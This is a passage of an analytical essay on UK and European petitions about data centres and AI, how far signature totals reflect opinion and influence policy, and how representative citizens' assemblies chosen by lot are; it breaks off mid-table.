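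Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin's petition had the advantage of a local dispute with an elected politician leading it. She is a Liberal Democrat councillor in Devon and the county's cabinet member for rural affairs, according to Data Centre Review's *Petition calls for moratorium on data centres, BESS outside AI Growth Zones*. Farmers Guardian credited the petition to the community of Great Torrington, where campaigners are fighting a proposed 1.5-gigawatt data campus. It collected more than 7,500 signatures in its first week. Its total was larger than that of a national group with a six-figure mailing list, although it also had ten more weeks to collect signatures.

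The training-data petition grew differently. It took 15 weeks to pass 10,000 signatures, an average of about 95 a day, and in the next 16 days it gained at most 463, or 29 a day. The slowdown would fit a push by supporters who wanted a government reply and eased off once they had earned one, but it would also fit a petition that had run out of interested people. The site doesn't show whether a union or an authors' society was helping Phelan.

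### The same demand with 181 signatures

Petitions with similar demands can get very different totals, which suggests that a petition's size does not mostly reflect public opinion. UK Parliament's *Require construction of data centres to be halted & find eco-friendly solution* called for a halt to building all new data centres until cleaner designs exist. It was open for six months and closed in January 2026 with 181 signatures. Lidstone's petition for a ban, a harsher version of the same idea, opened seven months later and had 4,115 signatures after three weeks. On 17 November, the Petitions Committee (2026) noted that it had passed 10,000 signatures, at least 55 times the earlier petition's total, and had received a reply.

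Some of the increase may be a real change in opinion. Data centres became much more prominent in Britain during 2026, with protests in London and Devon. About 140 data centres are now seeking grid connections totalling 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts on a recent winter's day, according to The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests*.

A change in opinion can't explain all of the 55-fold rise in signatures, though. For opinion alone to explain it, fewer than 2 per cent of adults would have to have wanted the halt in 2025, even if every adult in the country now wanted the ban. It's much more likely that many people would have agreed with the earlier petition but never saw it.

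The site's rules also widened the gap a little. Staff rejected another petition to stop data centre construction because Lidstone's was already open, and pointed the petitioner to hers, as UK Parliament explains on the rejected petition.

### Petitions about AI itself

The petitions with the fewest signatures are mostly about what AI might do to everyone. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* calls on the government to pursue an international agreement against building superintelligence and a safe path for other advanced AI. Bailey's *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* calls on the UK to back a treaty and keep humans in control of every use of force. This petition had 212 signatures after 19 days, and states were due to discuss the issue at the UN that month, so it had hardly any time left to influence the British position.

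Another petition, UK Parliament's *Review and Regulate AI to Protect Jobs and Prevent Mass Unemployment*, had 66 signatures on 9 June 2026. That is not a plausible estimate of how many people in Britain worry about losing their work to AI, and the 63 signatures for stopping superintelligence are no better a guide to how many people want that.

The wording of a demand can also put off people who broadly agree with it. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* closed with 85 signatures. Judging by the title, the petitioner wanted the government to carry out everything the assembly recommended. Many people who like the idea of an assembly would want Parliament to keep the final say, but the petition did not offer that option.

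Some demands never reach the public. Staff rejected the UK Parliament petition *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*, which called for an international coalition for this purpose. They said they were not clear what specific action the petitioner wanted, or that the UK government or Parliament was responsible for it. Woolley wanted nearly the same thing, but his petition said the government should seek an agreement, and staff accepted it.

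The rule is reasonable, since the government can't answer a demand that isn't addressed to it. But it is easier to satisfy for a planning matter than for a global risk. Ministers could try to ban new data centres next month. Someone worried about a laboratory in California has to work out which British action would help, and a person who can't won't be counted in the totals. The staff did invite the petitioner to try again with a clearer demand.

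### How much of the gap can opinion explain?

On 22 November 2026, Pownall's petition had 28,882 signatures. Woolley's had 63 on 3 June, so the gap is about 460-fold. A petition's total is the number of adults multiplied by the share who agree and by the chance that a supporter hears of it and signs. The number of adults, about 55 million, is the same for both petitions and cancels out. That leaves

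460 ≈ (ratio of the shares who agree) × (ratio of the chances of hearing and signing)

Suppose every adult in the country wants a consultation on data centres, which is the most generous assumption for anyone who thinks the totals reflect opinion. Opinion alone could then explain the gap between the two petitions' totals only if just 1 adult in 460, or 0.22 per cent, wanted a ban on superintelligence. If more people than that want one, supporters of the consultation must also have been more likely to hear of their petition or more willing to sign it.

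| Share of adults who want a ban on superintelligence | Most that opinion can explain | Least that must come from reach and willingness to sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22% | 460-fold | None |
| 1% | 100-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 46-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 115-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 230-fold |

The right-hand column contains minimums, because it assumes that everyone wants the consultation. If only half of adults do, each figure in it doubles.

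A survey by the polling firm Savanta gives some idea of the real share. According to The Ecologist, it found that a majority of people in Britain want the government and big technology companies to act to protect the environment from data centres. If everyone who wants action would also support a consultation, the true figures are between the values in the right-hand column and twice those values. For example, at 10 per cent support for a superintelligence ban, a supporter of the data centre consultation would have been between 46 and 92 times as likely as a supporter of the ban to hear of their petition and sign it.

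The sum can't show how many supporters heard of a petition but didn't sign it. Suppose, for illustration, that 7 per cent of supporters who hear of a petition sign it, the rate that Protect the Wild's list would have needed in the first three days. Woolley's 63 signatures would then mean that about 900 supporters of a ban had heard of his petition. If 10 per cent of adults, or 5.5 million people, want a ban, only about 1 in 6,000 of them would have known about the petition.

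Willingness to sign probably differs too. A British minister can refuse a data centre but can't stop an American or Chinese company from building a superintelligent system, and people who signed Woolley's petition could only hope that the government would persuade other countries. Someone may strongly support the ban but see no point in asking Westminster for it. Their decision not to sign would then reflect doubt about what the government can do, rather than disagreement with the demand.

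Woolley's petition had also been open longer when the signatures were counted, about 75 days against 27 for Pownall's, so the gap in signatures per day was even larger, at about 1,300-fold. Woolley's petition stayed open until September and may have grown after June. If it had ended with ten times as many signatures, the gap would still be 46-fold, and opinion alone could explain that only if fewer than 2.2 per cent of adults wanted a ban.

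### What a survey can and can't settle

A petition total on its own shows only the minimum level of public support. The 63 signatures for a ban on superintelligence show that at least one adult in 900,000 wants a ban, but every adult could want one. The 44,825 signatures on the largest petition show that at least 0.08 per cent of adults support its demand. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people, if all of them answered honestly, would estimate support for either demand to within about three percentage points.

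Survey results depend on the question. Savanta asked about data centres on behalf of Beyond Fossil Fuels, a campaign group with a view on the answer. Respondents who want "action" to protect the environment could support anything from a tougher rule on water use to Lidstone's ban. Most people will say yes to protecting the environment if they aren't told of any drawbacks. The government says that data centres bring jobs and economic growth and support public services, and a fair question would ask people to weigh those benefits against the environmental damage. A poll's sponsor chooses its wording much as a petition's creator does, though poll respondents can say no.

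A policymaker comparing the demands in the table would therefore want one survey that asked the same people about all of them (a moratorium, a consultation, a training-data law, a weapons treaty and a superintelligence ban), in random order and with the main argument for and against each. It could also ask whether they had heard of any petition on the subject. The share of each demand's supporters who had heard of one would show how much of the gap was due to reach, and the rest would be due to willingness to sign. People's memories of petitions are unreliable, but the gap is 460-fold, so the estimate could tolerate large errors.

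Such a survey would probably have missed some of the issues in the petitions, because a pollster in London writing ten questions about AI would be unlikely to think of them. For example, Cottle-Hunkin's petition mentions reports that farmers face the threat of compulsory purchase, and suggests that developers may choose sites outside the Growth Zones to escape scrutiny.

Ministers have pointed the signers of Pownall's petition to a consultation that was already open. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) invites comments on planning policy for data centres until 8 January 2027. It applies only to England, whereas the petition asks for a UK-wide consultation. Anyone may respond, so a group with 140,000 email addresses could supply most of the replies.

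### A check from Scotland

Scotland has its own petition site, which Katherine Jones used to ask the Scottish Parliament to pause very large data centres until the government has assessed their effects. She petitioned on behalf of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity, and had 17,469 signatures. If all the signers live in Scotland, that is about 1 resident in 315, compared with about 1 UK resident in 1,500 for Cottle-Hunkin's larger total.

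Here the difference is only about fivefold, so opinion could in principle explain all of it. *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) reports that developers have planned or announced at least 6 gigawatts of data centres in Scotland, so Scots may well feel more strongly. But Alexander also says that Jones's organisation coordinates the campaigns against data centres across Scotland, so it could reach opponents in many places at once. Scottish petitions also have no six-month limit and can collect signatures until the parliament closes them.

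The Scottish total fits the British pattern, in which a demand about particular places does well when a known organisation or politician promotes it. It isn't an independent test, because Scots read much of the same press and can also sign the Westminster petitions. It also concerns the same subject, so it can't show whether an organised campaign about superintelligence or autonomous weapons would do as well.

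The Scottish site has one practical advantage. It states beside Jones's name that she created the petition on behalf of Action to Protect Rural Scotland. An official in Edinburgh can see that an organisation is behind a petition with 17,469 signatures, while an official in London would have to look up Robert Pownall to find out whether he represents one.

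## Whether petitions change policy

When a law changes after a petition, the petition may not be the cause. More than 10,000 people signed a British petition to require voter ID at all elections, and Parliament later made voters show identification. But the Conservatives had promised this in their 2017 manifesto and would probably have done it anyway. Petitioners also lobby MPs, hold protests and talk to the press, so it's hard to tell which of these persuaded a minister. People can also miss a petition's influence, for example when a minister publicly refuses a demand and adopts half of it two years later.

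Researchers could isolate the effect of petitions by starting them for a random half of a list of demands and checking whether governments met more of those demands than of the rest. Nobody has done this for national policy. Researchers instead compare petitions with one another, which shows what kinds of demand governments meet but not whether they would have met them without a petition.

### What became of 460 British petitions

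Between June 2017 and November 2019, 460 petitions on the UK Parliament's site gathered at least 10,000 signatures. A researcher and three doctoral students checked whether the government had done what each petition asked by the end of 2022. One team member searched legislation, official reports and press coverage, another repeated the search, and the whole team had to agree on the verdict.

The government had met 22 per cent of the demands. It had granted 52 per cent of the 33 petitions to leave a policy alone, compared with 19 per cent of the 427 petitions for a change.

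When people opened rival petitions on the same subject, the side defending current policy usually won. A government can satisfy a petition against banning grouse shooting by doing nothing, whereas a ban would need a bill and time in Parliament, and would face opposition from landowners. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern among professional lobbyists in Washington, where policy stayed as it was in 58 of the 98 disputes they followed. Refusing to act is a decision, so it's fair to count petitions that defend current policy as successes. But the 52 per cent is weak evidence of petitions' influence, because most policies survive most years without anyone petitioning for them.

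The number of signatures made no detectable difference to whether the government met a petition's demands. It met 20 per cent of demands with 100,000 signatures or more, and 22 per cent of those with fewer. The signature count had no significant effect in any statistical model that included it. Only 76 petitions reached 100,000, though, so the data can't exclude a modest effect. The figures are consistent with large petitions being anywhere from about twelve percentage points less likely to succeed than smaller ones to about eight points more likely.

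Since nearly every petition with 100,000 signatures gets a debate and few smaller ones do, the result also suggests that debates rarely change the government's mind. One petitioner campaigned several times for drivers who hit cats to have the cats checked for a microchip. The second petition fell short of 100,000 signatures and the third passed that number, but ministers responded in the same way to both.

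The governing party's position mattered much more. The team compared each demand with the Conservatives' 2017 manifesto and with the government's written reply.

| Manifesto and official reply | Demands met, 10,000 to 99,999 signatures | Demands met, 100,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both in favour | About 79% | About 64% |
| Manifesto in favour, reply against | About 21% | None |
| Both against | 7 to 8% | 7 to 8% |
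| Not in the manifesto, reply against | 2% (3 of 141) | None (0 of 20) |

Among petitions on subjects in the manifesto, the odds of success were 15 times higher if the party had supported the demand. A supportive official reply multiplied the odds by about 35 compared with a hostile one, and a non-committal reply multiplied them by about 11. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 35 doesn't make success 35 times as likely. A petition with a 4 per cent chance of success after a hostile reply would have about a 59 per cent chance after a supportive one.

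Civil servants write the reply knowing what ministers intend to do, so a supportive reply mostly announces a decision that ministers have already made or are close to making, rather than causing it.

Some petitions may have reminded the government of its promises. The government did not carry out every demand that it had supported in both the manifesto and its reply to the petition. For example, it did not meet a petition's demand to stop detaining autistic people in hospital units. The research team infers that petitions can push a government to keep its promises, but showing this would require checking whether the government kept fewer of the promises that nobody had petitioned about, which the team did not do.

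A few petitions that opposed the party's stated position succeeded, including ones to stop fracking and to bring back bursaries for student nurses. In both cases, many other people were pressing for the same thing.

The study covers one party's time in government, which was dominated by Brexit and then Covid-19. It includes only petitions with at least 10,000 signatures, so it can't show whether 20,000 signatures do more than 200. Its coders had to mark every demand as met or unmet and couldn't record a compromise.

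### Why a larger total may not persuade ministers

According to one theory of lobbying, politicians respond to large numbers of signatures or letters because they fear losing votes. Signing a petition or writing to a legislator takes effort, so a large total shows that many voters care. The British results don't fit this theory well, and one possible explanation is that the internet has made signing too easy.

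According to a rival theory, politicians consider whether a message is believable. On a subject in their manifesto, they already have a position and will follow it. On an obscure subject, a few thousand signatures seem to come from real constituents, while 300,000 look like the work of an interest group. If so, large petitions on obscure subjects should succeed less often than small ones. None of the 20 large petitions on such subjects succeeded, compared with 3 of the 141 small ones, but with so few successes the difference could easily be chance.

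Experiments on other ways of contacting politicians have had mixed results. Bergan (2009) found in a New Hampshire field experiment that messages from the public changed how state legislators voted. Wynes and colleagues (2021) found that extra messages about climate change made Canadian MPs only marginally more likely to post in favour of climate policy. A state legislator deciding how to vote on a particular bill may be easier to move than a minister whose party settled its position before the election.

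### MPs speak up even when ministers don't move

According to PoliSciData's *Online Petitions Boost MP Advocacy Despite Party Constraints*, a summary of a 2021 article by political scientist Jack Blumenau, MPs were more likely to argue for a petition's cause in a parliamentary debate when more of their constituents had signed it. An MP for a farming area will often speak about farming anyway, so Blumenau also looked at debates on the same issues without a petition. MPs reflected their constituents' views more closely in the petition debates.

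Party discipline limited the effect. PoliSciData doesn't report the size of the effect, so a reader can't tell whether a hundred extra signers make a speech slightly or much more likely. It does report a stronger link in safe seats than in competitive ones. That would be surprising, because MPs in competitive seats have the most to lose by ignoring their constituents, although MPs in safe seats may feel freer to depart from the party line. The claim about safe seats needs better support than a short summary before anyone relies on it.

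Blumenau's result is compatible with the finding that signature totals hardly matter, because the two studies measure different things. A petition with 100,000 signatures has about 154 in the average constituency, but it may have 600 in one and 40 in another. Blumenau asked whether the MP for the first constituency is more likely to speak than the MP for the second. The 460-petition study compared how likely the government is to act on a petition with 100,000 signatures and on one with 20,000.

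An MP also risks little by speaking in a petition debate, since the debate doesn't end in a vote that binds ministers. Changing the law usually takes the government's support, and ministers answer to their party and its manifesto. The MPs who told Matthews that petitions rarely affect policy were therefore describing a system in which MPs may respond to signers but the government mostly doesn't.

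### What a million European signatures have achieved

The outcomes of European Citizens' Initiatives are easier to trace than those of British petitions because the Commission issues formal replies, although sources disagree even about how many initiatives there have been.

The sources disagree mostly because they use different dates and definitions. In early December 2023, the European Commission's *Review of the application of the European Citizens' Initiative Regulation* (2023) listed the reply to Fur Free Europe, the tenth successful initiative, as pending. Euronews (August 2025) reported that organisers had launched 144 initiatives, and quoted the law professor Alberto Alemanno, who counted 121 registered. The figure of 144 probably includes initiatives that the Commission refused to register, since *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy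 institute PISM, counts 24 refusals.

By March 2026, 127 initiatives had been registered. PISM counts 12 as successful because the Commission had replied to them, while the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026) lists 14 that had collected enough valid signatures. Organisers of 73 others had collected too few signatures, and 27 had withdrawn. In June the European Commission (2026) replied to the fourteenth, and in November organisers submitted another, asking the EU to suspend its association agreement with Israel.

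Roughly one in nine registered European Citizens' Initiatives has reached a million signatures. PISM finds that only two of the initiatives that reached this threshold led to concrete changes in EU law. The Commission has rejected most of their main demands, though it has often offered smaller measures.

| Initiative | What organisers wanted | What the Commission did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right2Water | A recognised human right to water, and no liberalisation of water services | Declined to recognise the right; a 2020 directive improved access to drinking water |
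| Ban Glyphosate | A ban on the weedkiller | Renewed its approval for five years; a 2019 regulation gave the public access to industry safety studies |
| End the Cage Age | An end to cages for farm animals | Promised a proposal by the end of 2023 and missed the deadline |
| One of Us | No EU money for research on human embryos | Refused |
| Minority SafePack | Nine measures to protect minorities | Refused all nine |
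| Save Bees and Farmers | No synthetic pesticides by 2035 | Proposed no new law |
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | A timetable in law to end animal testing | Published a non-binding roadmap in June 2026 |
| My Voice, My Choice | An EU fund for women who need an abortion abroad | Refused a new fund; let member states use an existing one |
| Stop Destroying Videogames | A duty to leave games playable after support ends | Proposed no law; planned talks on an industry code |

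Neither of the two laws gave organisers the main thing they had asked for. *From Petition to Policy* (Brandt, 2026), a legal analysis of the first ten successes, explains that organisers still got something because they were pushing in a direction officials were already considering. EU institutions were already negotiating rules on public contracts when the Right2Water campaign was collecting signatures, and the Commission had concerns about including water. The final directive left water services out. The demand to end cages fitted the Commission's farming strategy of the time.

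A promise made in those conditions can lapse when the politics change. In 2023, the European Commission told the organisers of Save Bees and Farmers that a pesticide regulation already before the EU's legislators would address their concerns. Ten months later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, withdrew the regulation. The organisers of End the Cage Age have taken the Commission to court over its missed deadline.

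Petitioners may find it hard to change policy. The European Commission refused One of Us, which 1.7 million people had signed, and the EU's highest court held in 2019 that the Commission must hear organisers and give reasons but need not propose a law. The court took the same view of Minority SafePack in 2025, even though the European Parliament had backed its demands. The number of signatures evidently doesn't decide the outcome, and neither does funding. The organisers of Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics reported €2.2 million in funding and got a roadmap, while Right2Water reported €140,000 and got a directive.

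The European Commission (2026) says that initiatives have led to "tangible outcomes". But The ECI Campaign (2026), which wants the Commission to have stronger duties, reports that organisers of the first eleven successful initiatives were all disappointed with the follow-up. Both accounts can be accurate. The Commission refused to create a new fund in response to the abortion initiative, but one of the initiative's organisers still called this a "historic decision" because it confirmed that countries could spend existing EU money on access to abortion.

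Brandt also defends the Commission's caution. Well-funded or well-organised groups lead many initiatives, and a million signatures can come mostly from a few countries, so the Commission has to consider people who could never have launched an initiative. If signature totals are poor evidence of what the public wants, it is sensible for officials not to be bound by them. The argument is a weaker defence of promising a law and then not proposing it.

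### Road pricing and digital ID

Averages could hide an effect that appears only when a petition is enormous. Two British petitions are large enough to test that idea.

In early 2007, about 1.8 million people signed a petition on the Downing Street site against charging drivers by the mile. Prime Minister Tony Blair emailed them to say that the government had not decided whether to introduce a national scheme and that traffic would get worse if nobody acted. The Labour government never introduced one.

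The petition was probably part of the reason, because it made the political risk clear. But Blair left office that June, the technology was expensive and untried, and voters showed their dislike in other ways. In December 2008, people in Greater Manchester voted by nearly four to one against a local congestion charge, even though it came with a large investment in public transport. The idea also survived, and in November 2025 another Labour government announced a mileage charge for electric cars from 2028, largely because drivers who switch to them stop paying fuel duty.

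The digital ID petition grew faster. In September 2025, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that people would need a digital ID to prove their right to work in the UK. A petition against digital ID cards passed two million signatures within days and ended with 2,984,191, about 1 for every 23 residents. The government replied that it would go ahead, and MPs debated the petition on 8 December 2025. In January 2026, ministers dropped the requirement for workers to sign up but kept the plans for digital right-to-work checks and an optional digital ID.

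The petition appears to have worked, but the government also faced other pressure in the same four months. All the main opposition parties attacked the plan, as did some Labour MPs. Polling by More in Common found that net support, the share in favour minus the share against, fell from plus 35 points in early summer to minus 14 just after Starmer's announcement. The polls alone would have given a minister good reason to retreat. The petition did show, more vividly than a poll, that opponents were numerous and angry enough to act quickly.

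The case also shows a problem with marking petitions as met or unmet. The petition asked the government not to introduce digital ID, so a strict coder would mark it as unmet. But many signers were probably most worried about being forced to have one, and on that point they got what they wanted.

### Two disputes about AI

South Korea's education ministry planned to introduce AI-powered digital textbooks in schools from March 2025. In mid-2024, more than 50,000 people signed a petition on the National Assembly's site asking the ministry to postpone them, enough to send it to a parliamentary committee. In December, the Assembly voted to downgrade the textbooks to supplementary material, which schools need not use. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, though the ministry let schools decide whether to use the textbooks that year. The Assembly passed the change again in August,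 and it became law.

Between the two votes, Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had promoted the textbooks, lost the presidency after declaring martial law, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election in June 2025. Lee's party already held a majority in the Assembly and had opposed the textbooks. Teachers' unions had also campaigned against them, and critics complained about the cost and the rush. The petition may have helped put the issue on the Assembly's agenda in 2024, but the change of president explains much better why the law took effect in 2025 and not before.

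In December 2024, the British government opened a consultation on AI and copyright in which people could choose between several options. The government's preferred option would let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. The consultation received more than 11,000 responses. Among people who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted companies to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option. In March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

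The 88 per cent showed ministers that almost nobody in the affected trades would defend the plan, though it isn't an estimate of public opinion, because creative workers had far more reason to respond than anyone else. Ministers faced the same opposition elsewhere. Famous musicians released a silent album in protest, newspapers ran a joint campaign on their front pages, and the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over a data bill in 2025. To get the bill passed, ministers agreed to report on the economic effects of the options, and they abandoned their preferred option when they published that report.

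### A demand that no party has adopted

People who opposed road pricing, compulsory digital ID, AI textbooks and the copyright exception were trying to stop something a government had proposed, which is easier than getting a government to start something new. People who petition for a licensing law, a pause in training the most powerful models or a treaty on superintelligence need the government to act, because AI companies will carry on as before if ministers do nothing.

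An illustrator who wants to keep earning a living as she does now may think of herself as defending the status quo, but that doesn't always mean defending current policy. She was defending current policy when she objected to the copyright exception. If she signs Phelan's petition for a duty to disclose training data, however, she is asking for a new law, so the 19 per cent figure is a better guide to her chances than the 52 per cent one.

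A petition is even less likely to succeed if no party has taken up the idea. In a study of 460 petitions, 195 raised subjects missing from the governing party's manifesto, and the government opposed 161 of those. It later did what 3 of the 161 had asked, just under 2 per cent, though with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5 per cent. A petition for an AI pause that passed 10,000 signatures would probably receive a hostile reply, and the record gives little reason to expect that reaching 100,000 would change that response.

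AI might be an exception. The government was content with its existing policy on most of the issues those 161 petitions raised, but ministers' views on AI are less settled, and they abandoned their copyright proposal in little more than a year. A party still forming its position may also learn from a petition that a party with a finished manifesto would ignore. The study does not cover this possibility, because its coders took the 2017 manifesto as fixed and did not ask how earlier petitions might have shaped it.

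Petitioners can improve their chances by choosing when to ask. Right2Water's organisers gained most from a law that was already under negotiation. Reclaim Your Face, a European initiative against mass surveillance with facial recognition, fell far short of a million signatures, but it ran while EU legislators were writing the AI Act. The final law bans some uses of facial recognition and restricts live use by the police. Other campaigners and many members of the European Parliament also wanted those limits, so the initiative doesn't deserve all the credit. Still, its supporters got more of what they wanted than the 1.7 million people who signed One of Us.

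By contrast, an initiative on "sovereign AI governance", which the European Commission registered on 6 October 2026 according to its *News*, has to wait for the procedure. If its organisers began collecting signatures that day and the procedure took the full 27 months, the Commission would reply in January 2029.

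## How representative citizens' assemblies are

People decide for themselves whether to sign a petition. Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people by lot, but nearly everybody declines, so the people who take part have still partly chosen themselves.

### From 10,000 letters to 40 members

Suppose a government wants an assembly of 40 people to consider whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful AI models. Organisers write to 10,000 people chosen at random from a register or a list of addresses. If 4 per cent say yes, the organisers draw the 40 members from those 400 volunteers.

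The list that organisers draw names from leaves some people out before selection begins. According to Bürgerrat's *How sortition works*, organisers of one German assembly used municipal registers, which include people without a landline, but only German citizens over 16 could be chosen. Electoral registers may miss immigrants and homeless people, as Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*.

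A simple draw from the 400 volunteers would reproduce any imbalance among them. If 30 per cent of adults have a degree but half the volunteers do, the draw would produce about 20 graduates, when 12 would match the country. Most organisers therefore use stratified selection, drawing lots so that the group matches the population on set traits such as age, sex, region and education. They set a quota for each trait, for example 11 to 13 graduates, and accept only groups that meet all the quotas.

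If the assembly has 12 graduates, each of the 200 graduates in the pool had a 6 per cent chance of a place, and each of the 200 other people had a 14 per cent chance. The difference makes up for graduates' greater readiness to volunteer. Of the 3,000 graduates who received a letter, 12 became members, as did 28 of the 7,000 other people, which is 0.4 per cent of each group.

### What quotas can't correct

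Quotas balance an assembly only on the traits that organisers list. Suppose half of adults follow politics closely and are four times as likely as the rest to accept an invitation, whatever their education. A pool of 400 people who accept will contain about 320 who follow politics closely and 80 who don't. A 40-person assembly drawn from that pool that meets every quota will have about 32 of the first group and 8 of the second, instead of 20 of each.

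If 70 per cent of people who follow politics want licences for AI companies and 50 per cent of the others do, support in the country is 60 per cent. In the assembly it will be about 66 per cent before anyone has heard any evidence, because more of its members follow politics. Writing to 100,000 people wouldn't help, because the larger pool would have the same mix. Trust in government and spare time can have the same effect. The 9,600 people who declined may include many who expect ministers to ignore the result or who work at weekends. The link between taking part and opinion is the correlation in Meng's formula, and quotas reduce it only as far as opinions vary with the traits the quotas cover.

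Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations of them. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that an assembly may have the right number of women and the right number of young people but hardly any young women. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a group would need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 people to include just one person for each combination of five age groups, five income groups, five levels of education, five regions and two sexes.

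Organisers could add political interest to the list. *Reconsidering Diversity*, by Talukder and Paulis, treats it as neglected in recruitment. The Dutch climate assembly had a quota for opinions on climate change. In the example above, organisers would need to pick 20 of the 80 volunteers who don't follow politics. But those 80 volunteered to spend several days discussing policy, so they are probably unusual among people who don't follow politics. Also, a minister who set quotas by attitude to AI would be accused of fixing the result.

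### Giving every volunteer a fair chance

Quotas on six or seven traits at once are hard to meet, because each member counts towards all of them. A young man from the north may help meet one quota but push the number of men over its limit. Older computer programs added members one at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. They usually found a group that met the quotas, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

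Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested a widely used program of this kind on the records of ten real assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. One assembly closely resembled the example above, with 404 volunteers for 40 places. The average chance of selection was 9.9 per cent, but the volunteer least likely to be selected had a chance of at most 0.11 per cent.

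The people who lost out tended to have several traits that were overrepresented in the pool. Their greater willingness to volunteer could not fully offset this, because their chance of selection from the pool was typically less than a hundredth of the average. When 2 to 5 per cent of people accept an invitation, even someone certain to accept is only 20 to 50 times as likely as average to do so.

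Flanigan and colleagues' own algorithm, Leximin, works with whole groups:

1. It starts with a few groups of 40 that meet every quota.
2. It works out how often to pick each group so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.
3. It searches for another valid group that would make the chances more equal, adds it and repeats the second step. It stops when no group would help.
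4. It picks one group at random, using the probabilities it has worked out.

In the case with 404 volunteers, Leximin raised the lowest chance of being selected to 4.7 per cent, the highest any method can achieve under those quotas. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used Leximin to select more than 40 groups.

Organisers can also show volunteers their chances of being selected. For an assembly in Michigan, they listed 1,000 possible groups, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits in a live lottery. A volunteer who appeared in 47 of the groups could see that her chance was 4.7 per cent.

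Unequal chances of selection give people a reason to lie. In the first example, a graduate could raise her chance from 6 to 14 per cent by claiming to have no degree. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) examines methods meant to keep chances equal and resist such lies. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow, so that people's chances follow entirely from the quotas, which organisers already have to justify.

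All of this makes the draw fairer to volunteers, but it doesn't make the assembly much more representative of the country, because the older programs also met the quotas and no algorithm can select someone who declined to take part.

### How many people accept

Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 per cent for invitations to the 343 assemblies and similar events in the OECD's database that reported a usable figure. Nine in ten of these had rates below 11 per cent. About half the events in the database have no figure, and organisers with low rates may be less likely to report them.

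The share of invited people who agree to take part varies widely between assemblies. About one in ten of the 20,000 people invited to the Bundestag's assembly on nutrition accepted, and 160 became members, according to the German publisher oekom (2024). Assemblies in Bologna and Georgia reported acceptance rates of 17.5 and 44 per cent. *Explaining non-participation* (Jacquet, 2017) gives a range from 1 per cent for some American events to 30 per cent for the Australian Citizens' Parliament.

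Acceptance rates aren't all comparable. When organisers of a British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people in 2017, 55 per cent were interested in principle, but only 23 per cent agreed to enter the pool. A database could record either number as the acceptance rate.

Jacquet also studied why people refuse to take part. According to Spada and Peixoto's summary, some people concentrate on their private lives, feel they know too little about politics or dislike public meetings. Others have a scheduling conflict, feel alienated from politics or doubt that the event will change anything. Few of these reasons have much to do with age, sex or region, so quotas on those traits do little to bring these people in.

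### How volunteers differ from everyone else

Without quotas, the differences are easy to see. Lisbon's assembly didn't use stratified selection, and its members more often had white-collar jobs and more education, much like elected politicians, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*

Assemblies chosen with quotas can still differ from the population in their attitudes. In 2024, the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up an assembly called the Good Council to discuss wealth inequality and give away €25 million of her money. Organisers drew 10,000 residents at random and used Flanigan and colleagues' method to choose 50 members. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed the members, the volunteers who were not chosen and a separate sample of the population in *The Good Council*.

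The volunteers were more politically active than the population and more in favour of redistribution, and the quotas didn't remove the difference. Because organisers had chosen at random among the volunteers, the researchers could also measure the effect of six weekends of discussion. Members learned more about the distribution of wealth and converged on details such as a €1 million tax allowance, but their average support for redistribution didn't rise. The assembly favoured redistribution mainly because of who had volunteered. An heiress's plan to give away her fortune may have attracted unusually sympathetic volunteers, but an assembly on AI could just as easily attract people who are already worried about AI or excited by it.

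Another Austrian experiment found differences in outlook and education. In 2023, the federal government held one-day assemblies in all nine states on the lessons of the pandemic, and the national statistics office sent invitations to 14,999 people. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports that the odds of accepting were about 2.4 times as high for people with a school-leaving certificate that qualifies them for university as for people without one.

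Assembly members also felt more in control of their lives, averaging 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.50 in a survey of about 2,600 other Austrians. A typical member felt more in control than roughly three quarters of the survey's respondents. Age may explain some of the gap, since the survey targeted people under 60 and the assemblies included older people, who scored somewhat higher. People who feel little control over their lives may also be the most afraid of losing their jobs to AI. If so, an assembly on AI would tend to have too few people with that fear.

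*Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports a survey experiment in which even small departures from representativeness made people see an assembly as less legitimate.

### How far 40 people can differ from the country by chance

Even if everyone accepted, 40 people would be a small sample. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error for a group drawn at random is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

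where n is the number of members and p is the share of the public that holds an opinion. The margin is widest when the public is evenly split. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least half the members would start out opposed to a measure that 60 per cent of the public supports.

| Members | Margin of error | Chance of starting without a majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | ±15 points | About 1 in 8 |
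| 100 | ±10 points | About 1 in 37 |
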